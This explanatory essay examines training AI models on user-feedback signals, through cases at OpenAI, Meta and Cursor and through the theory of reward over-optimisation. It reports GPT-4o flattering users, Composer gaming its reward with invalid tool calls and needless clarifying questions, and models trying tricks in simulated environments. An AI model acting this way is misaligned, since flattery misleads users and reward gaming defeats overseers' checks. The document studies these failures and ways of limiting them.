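OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it, so the testers had little but their impressions to offer. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The A/B tests were a poor substitute because they measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward already favoured answers that users liked. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both.

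### The withdrawal and what followed

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users had an older version by late Tuesday.

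OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and consider an early trial for volunteers. It also said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. The most important promise was to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. If OpenAI keeps this promise, its testers' doubts can stop a release. But it can still use users' ratings in the reward and A/B results to choose between the versions that pass.

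The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because the version OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG, which dated from late March, because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. In March, before HH was released, he and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor.

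Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The cases extended through the spring and summer of 2025, so a version that was public for a few days can't explain them all. They don't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but they are a reason to doubt that frequent use is always a sign of benefit. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, participants who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. In either case, the company could not tell from a return visit alone whether it had helped someone.

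OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that users were not connecting with the new, safer version. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company had improved its checks on releases, but it was still trying to increase daily active users, a trace that the sycophantic version had raised.

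### Meta's experiment with heart emoji

Meta also trained a model on users' approval, using "love reactions", the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The researchers varied only the weight on this signal, so their results show its effect more clearly than the GPT-4o case does.

Only about one response in 1,000 receives a heart. Han and colleagues still preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings, partly because hearts were more closely associated with users returning. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearted responses on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and satisfied users may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

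The researchers used a million examples to train a reward model that predicts whether a response will receive a heart. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot's model, none directly optimised for hearts. The reward model's average score for each version on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had observed in A/B tests.

Meta next trained three copies of a model with 70 billion parameters. At each step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training made the answer with the highest reward more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. All three copies had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from expert annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 for one copy, 0.1 for another and 0.3 for the third. Meta then randomly assigned users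 to the three copies and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. For the copy with a weight of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of under 1% to nearly 19%. The interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

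People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages in the training data containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. As a result, the trained model learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the model wished them well and said goodbye. In another, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both copies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the copy that wasn't.

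Safety scores also fell. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may want a warm tone.

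Han and colleagues write that their method can raise hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the copy with the 28% gain scored 16% lower on helpfulness. They preferred the copy with a weight of 0.1 and saw no reward hacking in it, meaning it did not exploit the reward with repeated goodbyes. But that copy already showed about 60% of the 28% copy's rise in "bye", with only about a third of its gain in hearts.

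The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts to the trained models, but this was not a good guide to quality because users gave some hearts for a pleasant ending. A correlation of 0.95 between a reward model and a trace is therefore little evidence of how much error the trace itself contains. The direction of this error can also vary, since HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and Meta's model was too inclined to end them.

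### How Cursor trains on edits

Code edits might be a better guide to value than heart reactions, because a programmer who accepts a piece of code usually has to run it, and broken code soon causes problems. Cursor has used data on these edits for two products.

The simpler product, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with an example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

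0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It can't raise its reward by always staying silent, because it would miss the gains from good suggestions. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the old version made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to about 537. Programmers would get almost the same amount of accepted help with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement if the accepted suggestions are as good as before.

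Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can read files, run commands and make several edits in response to one request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training loop that Cursor had introduced for it by March 2026. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of text and code from its use, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests it for serious regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed matters because the training data then comes from the model that Cursor is adjusting, or from one very close to it.

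In an A/B test, the loop changed three measures for the version called Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the sample size or the margin of error. These measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are better evidence that the loop raised its target than that the code improved. An edit may stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has examined it. GitHub's measures for its Copilot assistant have a similar problem. *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase in characters that users accept and retain, and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Counting retained characters excludes suggestions that people accept and soon delete, but a model could raise the count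 by writing longer code.

### Two exploits in Cursor's loop

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, the formatted commands it uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.4. A broken call has an effective reward of 0 because the example disappears from the data. Training therefore favours the broken call whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but this difference in reward is enough to produce them without any intention to deceive. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting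 them as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the code it wrote and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have continued to fall steeply if Cursor had not noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward had avoided this kind of problem by giving a good suggestion a higher reward than no suggestion.

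### Do real users make exploits easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk when a model trains on real use, but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users will object if their work isn't done, so each attempted exploit in effect becomes a bug report.

A simulation always differs somewhat from real work, and models can learn to exploit the difference. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Cursor has also reported unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5, which it trained on many artificial tasks. Training on real work removes exploits that depend on the artificial setting.

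However, Jackson and colleagues make a large assumption when they write that a higher reward leads to a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". If it did, the proxy would match the underlying value and there would be nothing to exploit. Both of Cursor's exploits existed because the reward left out something users wanted.

Cursor's experience also supports monitoring more than complaints as a way to find problems. Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring revealed the excess of clarifying questions, but they do not say what revealed the broken tool calls. Monitoring can work equally well without real users. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model in simulated coding sessions. The researchers noticed that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times to use only the terminal, so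 they added rewards to correct such behaviour.

Users are probably good at catching exploits that cause a failure they can easily check, such as a program that won't start, but several other kinds would be harder for them to catch.

Users may like sycophantic behaviour, and those who do will not report it as a fault. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in Science with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. People still preferred such models. Schechner (2026) reports in *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* that one user started crying when OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o.

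The harm may also appear too late to affect the feedback. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programmers often accepted incorrect code that passed their own simple tests, and Composer's users could make the same mistake. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. That should help with unfinished work, but less with faults that users can't see in the finished product.

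Sometimes users object, but their objections are left out of training. A programmer who received a broken tool call saw the task fail, but Cursor had discarded the example. Other exploits are noticeable only across many conversations. A single clarifying question seems reasonable to the person who receives it, but someone who sees thousands of conversations can tell that Composer has become reluctant to edit. Averages can also hide an exploit that affects only a few users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

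Finally, output that a user approves may create work for somebody else. A programmer who accepts 400 lines of AI-written code finishes sooner, but a colleague has to check them. Cursor's reward comes from the person who made the request, so it could fail to reflect the colleague's extra work at all.

### A target for engineers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company where this burden on colleagues grew. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it. The target applied to people, and the study doesn't involve training a model on the count.

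The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests before the target to 44.3 in April 2026. The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI tools, and used other developers in the same months to account for general trends. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at April 2026 levels of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, one of which was not statistically significant.

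Engineers could have met such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces or submitting trivial changes. He and colleagues looked for four signs of this.

| Sign of gaming | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| A sudden rise after the announcement | A rise of about 10%, with most of the growth after developers adopted AI |
| Smaller pull requests | The median size grew from 35 to 61 lines |
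| Mostly routine changes | New features grew 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests |
| Much longer hours | Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain |

These results are good evidence against the simplest kinds of gaming, but they do not show that the engineers did twice as much useful work. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, which would make pull requests larger. Some of the bug fixes may repair faults in other AI-written code. The timing is also less conclusive than it looks, since an engineer who felt pressure to raise the count might respond by adopting AI. Engineers who never adopted it faced the same target but lacked such an easy way to reach it.

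The usual indicators of quality do not confirm gaming either. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the week after AI-written code was merged, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but also more likely to submit a new feature. The two increases were almost equal, which suggests that these developers were busier in general, not spending unusual effort on repairs.

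However, these indicators depend partly on how carefully people check the changes. A reviewer who approves everything keeps the merge rate high, and nobody will undo a change because of a fault they haven't found. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over the early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

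This may have been a sensible use of automation if the automated reviewers found the faults people would have found. The study could not test that because it had no data on incidents or on how easy the code would be to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage. The count also excluded the cost of the AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

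The company's target therefore led to more output and probably more real work, but it did not reward human review, which became thinner without anyone needing to cheat. Unlike the goodbyes and the broken tool calls, this result was not plainly undesirable.

### How quickly people noticed

The table compares how people found each problem and what the target or test measure showed at the time. In the last case, the problem is that human review declined, which may or may not have harmed the code.

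| Case | What revealed the problem | Time | Target or test measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April update | Testers' impressions, then complaints and monitoring | Doubts before launch; withdrawal began within three days | A/B results were good |
| GPT-4o, March version | Emails from users, later research and reports of harm | About five months until a less validating default model | Recent updates had increased usage |
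| Meta's hearts | Researchers read the responses in the A/B test | Not reported | Hearts rose by up to 28% |
| Cursor's clarifying questions | Monitoring of the share of responses with edits | Not reported | No penalty for avoiding edits |
| Engineers' pull requests | Researchers analysed review records | Study published 13 months after the target | Output doubled |

OpenAI acted fastest when the change was sudden and users could share absurd examples. The milder flattery of the March version continued for much longer, even though the first strange emails had arrived before the April launch. Managers at the company that He and colleagues studied may have noticed the strain on reviewers well before the researchers published, since the company began approving some pull requests automatically. But they would not have seen that strain in the count they had chosen to measure success.

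Jackson and colleagues do not report how long Cursor's exploits lasted, so it is hard to judge their claim that real users expose cheating quickly. A fast training cycle lets a company repair a fault within hours of finding it, but also leaves less time to find the fault before the next release. OpenAI needed about two days of public use to decide that its update had failed. Cursor could train and release nine more versions in that time, at one every five hours.

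## Can a trace be optimised in moderation?

A complete ban on optimising traces would also have drawbacks. An expert can score a few hundred of the research assistant's summaries, but thousands of readers use them to answer questions that no test designer thought of. Their reactions can reveal failures that designed tests miss. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests that developers could tune chatbots on user behaviour such as regenerating an answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message, since paid annotators may not want what users want. He also warns that training becomes less stable as the reward becomes more specific.

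Removing a trace can also make a system worse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 experiment in which some users got roughly chronological feeds instead of feeds ranked by predicted engagement. These users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, and the share of untrustworthy content they saw rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual feeds also used measures of quality, so ranking by engagement doesn't explain the whole difference.

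In Gans's numerical example, mild training raised expected quality, but stronger training reduced it. Can a company get the early gain and avoid the later loss?

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The usual method is to penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the version that existed before reinforcement learning. Lambert writes that most RLHF systems in 2026 use this penalty:

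Penalised reward = M − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

Here M is the proxy reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows as the new model assigns more probability to answers that the reference model rarely gave.

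Suppose the assistant writes a plain summary 90% of the time and a catchy one 10% of the time. Readers cite only the catchy ones, so a catchy summary gets a reward of 1 and a plain one gets 0. Without a penalty, training would make every summary catchy. That would raise the average reward to 1, but the divergence would be 2.30, so with β = 0.5 the penalised reward would be −0.15. The penalised reward is highest when 45% of summaries are catchy. That share is 23% with β = 1 and 94% with β = 0.2.

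*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a tilt of the reference model towards high-reward answers. Gans's formula has the same form, with λ in place of β, and gives no stopping point. The penalty depends only on how much the probabilities change, so it is the same whether a rare summary that becomes more common is excellent or misleading.

Findings differ on how much the penalty helps. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation even when the model has moved the same distance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but also restricts what the model can learn.

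*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with a method that favours settings where small changes to the model make little difference to the reward. The KL penalty worked "decently well", but the other method did significantly better when the reward model was weak. A reward model trained on ambiguous traces may well be weak.

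### How heavy tails can defeat the penalty

The penalty limits how much probability can move, but not how large the errors can be in the outputs that become more likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can therefore fail if errors are heavy-tailed.

With the heavy-tailed error from the earlier table of cut-offs, doubling the size of an error makes it only eight times rarer. About one summary in 10 billion has an error above 1,000, and such errors average about 1,500. If the assistant learns to write one of these summaries in every 1,000, its average reward rises by 1.5, while the other 999 are no better than before. The divergence is only about 0.015. With a bell-curve error of the same standard deviation, raising the average error by 1.5 would require a divergence of at least 1.1.

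The assistant can gain the same reward with even less divergence if the errors are more extreme. If it instead writes one summary per million with an error above 1 million, the divergence is about 0.00003.

The proof shows that such exploits exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which might allow quality to improve. They also searched for extreme rewards in the Starling reward model. Using their highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Their earlier result for light-tailed, independent errors also applies to penalties. If quality is light-tailed too, weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit.

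Raw citation counts are riskier than Starling's scores, because a few papers receive thousands of citations. The company could cap the reward, for example by giving 1 if anyone cites a summary and 0 otherwise. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure but can distort the goal if true value is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses, and the assistant would get no extra reward for a summary that changed medical practice. A cap would not help in Gans's example, because the errors are small but largest for the worst output.

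### A stricter measure of distance

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ². KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the first exploit above, summaries with extreme errors become 10 million times more likely, which adds about 0.016 to KL but about 10,000 to χ².

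Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares, which is normally the choices two models make in the same situation. Their penalty compares how often each model ends up in each situation and takes each action there, which they call its occupancy measure. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system could stay close to the reference's choices by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, while glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

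They prove a lower bound on the change in true value:

Gain in G ÷ σ(G) ≥ (1/r) × [gain in M ÷ σ(M) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between M and G, and σ is the standard deviation, both computed over the reference model's outputs. In Gans's example, r is about 0.88, and the bound gives the following results.

| Penalty strength (λ) | Lowest possible change in quality | Actual change |
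|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| 0.01 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.005 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

The reward rises in all three rows, but the bound turns negative in the last, a sign that the company should stop. However, the company has to measure quality to estimate r. Overconfident summaries make up 2% of the output, so if an expert scored 50 random summaries, there would be a 36% chance that none was overconfident. In that case, the correlation in her sample would be perfect, and the penalty in the formula would disappear.

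Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in simulations. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for each method at the best penalty strength they found for it.

| Task | Reference model | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
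| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. The new penalty helped most with glucose control. In the chatbot task, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty strengths, which a company could do only if it had an independent measure of quality.

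### Early stopping needs an outside measure

Early stopping means ending training when quality peaks, even though the reward is still rising. The company can't identify the peak from the reward, so it has to measure something else at intervals.

A second reward model can't reveal flaws in a trace if it learns from the same trace. Lambert describes an experiment that split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each. After about 150,000 training samples, the chatbot's gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method can detect a chatbot that exploits one reward model's quirks, but not a flaw that both halves of the data share, such as readers' liking for confident errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

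Suppose that, in Gans's example, the company's pharmacologist accurately scores 200 summaries from each saved version of the assistant. The fall in quality from 0.857 to 0.784 would be about four times the standard error, so she would probably notice it. Her scores are useful because training has not optimised for them. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation pressure could exploit even the "true" reward in their chatbot experiment, which was a larger reward model. Even choosing the best of many saved versions by her scores is a mild form of selection, so the final check should use new summaries and preferably another expert.

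Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They worry that a highly capable system past that point may resist correction. This is less of a concern for an assistant that only writes summaries, because the company can let it pass the breaking point, see the expert's scores fall and restore an earlier version.

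### The Goldilocks result

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that maximising a proxy can be catastrophic, but that optimising it to the right degree can still be useful. In their model, a designer has a true reward for every outcome but can give an AI system only limited information about it. The system optimises a proxy based on that information.

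The negative result assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent of each other and of which outcomes the system can bring about. Under these assumptions, a system that knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy will end up below a safety threshold unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns rewards for reducing outages. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages but risks a catastrophic blackout.

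They call the positive result Goldilocks' Law. The system starts from P₀, which gives equal probability to every policy (a plan of action) that looks best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then chooses a new distribution P that maximises:

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀)

In this formula, unlike Gans's, a larger λ means more pressure. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the starting policies may really be better than others. Then, however little information the designer can give, some proxy and some λ above zero make the expected true reward higher than at the start.

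This makes sense because, when λ is close to zero, the change in true reward is proportional to its covariance with the proxy among the starting policies. If that covariance is positive, a small enough amount of optimisation will increase the true reward.

But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't show that citations are such a proxy, how to find the right pressure, or whether the gain is large enough to matter. The negative result assumes independent rewards, but real outcomes resemble each other and people can generalise between them. Marklund and colleagues also analyse groups of similar outcomes and argue that the designer would still need to provide too much information, but their argument relies on further simplifications. The positive result doesn't require independent rewards, so a reader can accept that result and still doubt that maximisation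 is always catastrophic.

### Surveys, quality ratings and cross-group approval

A company can also add other signals to the objective. Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence on this from public sources, leaked documents and a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms and several research institutions.

| Change to ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey | 12% fewer views of misinformation in a 15-day test |
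| Facebook used predictions of negative feedback, such as hiding a post | "Worth your time" answers up 3.3%; viral inflammatory content down 8–10% |
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, but higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group of users | Views up about 0.4% after a month, but overall activity lower after two years |

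The first two results suggest that mixed objectives can reduce specific harms. The last two suggest that a short test can favour the wrong version even when the company cares only about usage. But much of this evidence comes from the companies' own tests, and all of it dates from early 2024 or before. Ranking changes typically moved measures of well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

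Surveys have an advantage over clicks because the platform can choose whom to ask. A few very active users produce most clicks. Survey invitations sent to a random sample of users also reach people who rarely react to anything, although they may not answer.

Another option is bridging-based ranking, which favours content that people from opposed groups approve of. Suppose there are two political groups of equal size. One post is approved of by 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and a second post by 45% of each. The first post has the higher average approval, 50% to 45%, but a ranking that used the lower of each post's two figures would favour the second, 45% to 10%. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with politically diverse engagement tended to be of much higher quality. Twitter's researchers found that the fact-checking notes its cross-group method favoured were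 rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information.

### Each added signal can become a new proxy

Combining signals helps if their errors are independent. In the earlier bell-curve example, a summary with a citation score of 4 had an expected quality of 2. If the company averaged that score with a second, equally noisy measure with independent errors, an average of 4 would indicate an expected quality of about 2.7. But averaging would not cancel out errors that the two measures share, so if a confident tone raises both citations and survey answers, training will still favour it.

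A combined score can also fail when a model concentrates on its easiest component. In the gradient regularisation paper's mathematics experiments, a model trained without regularisation focused too much on the reward for correct formatting, and its answers became less accurate. Correcting for a known bias doesn't always help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a correction for answer length did not relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

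Survey answers are sparse, so platforms usually rank by a model's prediction of them. One platform told the workshop that these predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. The correlation is low partly because individual answers are noisy, but the ranking still optimises the prediction. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Political parties blamed Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" for more negative messages, but the switch increased the number of users who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have revealed the parties' complaint.

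People can manipulate the new signals too. Cunningham and colleagues write that users block or report content to lower its ranking for everyone else. Some platforms respond by capping the influence of these signals or by giving users trust scores. Cross-group approval is harder for one group of supporters to fake, but someone could run accounts that appear to belong to the other side. Ranking by cross-group approval would also favour bland posts and mistaken claims that both groups believe.

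### When limited use looks defensible

The company should first limit the optimisation pressure by fixing in advance how much weight the trace gets and how far the model may move from its reference. A small weight doesn't guarantee a small effect, since Meta's chatbot said goodbye more than twice as often when predicted hearts had a weight of only 0.1. But a small change makes it easier to find out what optimising the trace has altered by comparing the new version with the old one.

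Errors also need thin tails, and they should not be largest for the worst outputs. A random sample can miss the dangerous outputs, so the pharmacologist should also score the summaries with the highest rewards, which training will make more common. If those summaries are worse than ordinary ones, the company should not train on that reward, even if it correlates strongly with quality overall.

An independent check must measure what readers need and be able to block a release even when the trace looks good. Experts could compare the assistant's summaries with the original papers. In programming, Cursor's real-time training would be easier to defend if independent reviewers regularly looked for security flaws that users don't notice.

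Finally, the company must be able to undo the release before it does serious harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice. A company can take more risk with the order of search results than with advice about a child's medication, where one wrong answer may do permanent harm.

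## How is a trace kept out of the training data and the reward?

If a company decides to keep a trace for observation only, its engineers have to stop the record from reaching anything that shapes the assistant. Suppose a reader corrects the number of children in a summary of a migraine trial from 210 to 120. The interface sends a record of the edit to the company's servers, which store it in a table. Every week, a program counts the edits by subject for a dashboard. Other programs assemble training examples, calculate rewards and prepare new versions for release.

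| Stage | How the edit could shape the assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The assistant adapts its next answers to avoid edits | Send the record only to a monitoring log, with a purpose label |
| Storage | A training job reads the table or a copy of it | Separate storage and credentials |
| Dashboard | Engineers change settings to lower the count | Limits on who sees the totals |
| Training set | Unedited summaries become examples of good answers | Automatic checks on data flows, and records of where data came from |
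| Reward code | An edit, or a prediction of one, lowers the reward | An approved list of reward inputs, and audits of training runs |
| Release | The version with fewer edits wins | Rules for release decisions |

Meta has described its labels, flow checks and records of data flows in detail, although it built them for privacy. The list of reward inputs and the limits on dashboards are proposals.

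### Separate storage and credentials

The simplest control is to store the edits in their own database. The dashboard's account can read it but the training system's account can't, so any training job that tries to read the table will fail. This may be enough for a small company with a few engineers and one table to protect.

Credentials protect the original table of edits but not the files people make from it. For example, an analyst with permission to read the edits might combine them with the summaries, remove every summary that a reader corrected, and save the rest as "clean_summaries" in shared storage, where the training system can read it.

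In a post on purpose limitation, Meta (2024) reports a similar difficulty on a larger scale. To use access lists, it had to separate data physically so that each dataset had a single purpose, and engineers had to keep auditing the code and permissions. But the same code often processed data for several purposes, and these controls did not scale once privacy requirements spanned dozens of systems.

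In a leaked document that Vice published, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business wrote that they could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". ACS's *Facebook has lost control of your data* dates the document to 2021. A Facebook spokesperson, quoted in IAPP's *Leaked document suggests difficulty of controlling collected user data*, said it was inaccurate to conclude that the company could not comply with privacy regulations.

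### How Meta labels data and checks its use

Meta's Privacy Aware Infrastructure includes Policy Zones, a system that controls where data goes as well as who can open it. An engineer labels the data, and a central configuration lists the purposes that the label allows. In Meta's example, a rule allows "banana data" in smoothies and fruit baskets but not in banana bread.

The company first has to know what data it holds. Meta (2025) reports that it has catalogued millions of data assets over ten years and classifies them daily. A field's name may not show what the field contains. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of "age", which could be a person's age or how long a computer should keep a temporary file. At Meta, fixed rules settle about 85% of classifications, and a language model handles the less familiar rest. If the classifier mistakes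 personal data for a technical setting, the later controls won't protect it. The research assistant's company could make the same mistake with a column called "edits", which might contain readers' corrections or programmers' changes to the source code.

In a post on its data warehouse, Meta (2025) follows some messaging data, such as delivery times, through the system. An engineer attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA to the logger, the code that first writes the data to storage, so the data is labelled before it reaches any table. Meta controls who can create, attach and remove such labels. Anything derived from the data must have restrictions at least as strict as the original's.

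Suppose an engineer writes a database query that reads the messaging data and saves the number of messages each person sent per day. Policy Zones handles it in three steps:

1. A parser intercepts the query and works out which tables it reads, which table it writes, and how it transforms the data.
2. A second service collects the restrictions on every source table and compares them with the purpose of the query. It also checks that the output table has the right labels.
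3. If the flow is allowed, this service issues a cryptographically signed token. The service that guards the warehouse checks the token before it opens the data.

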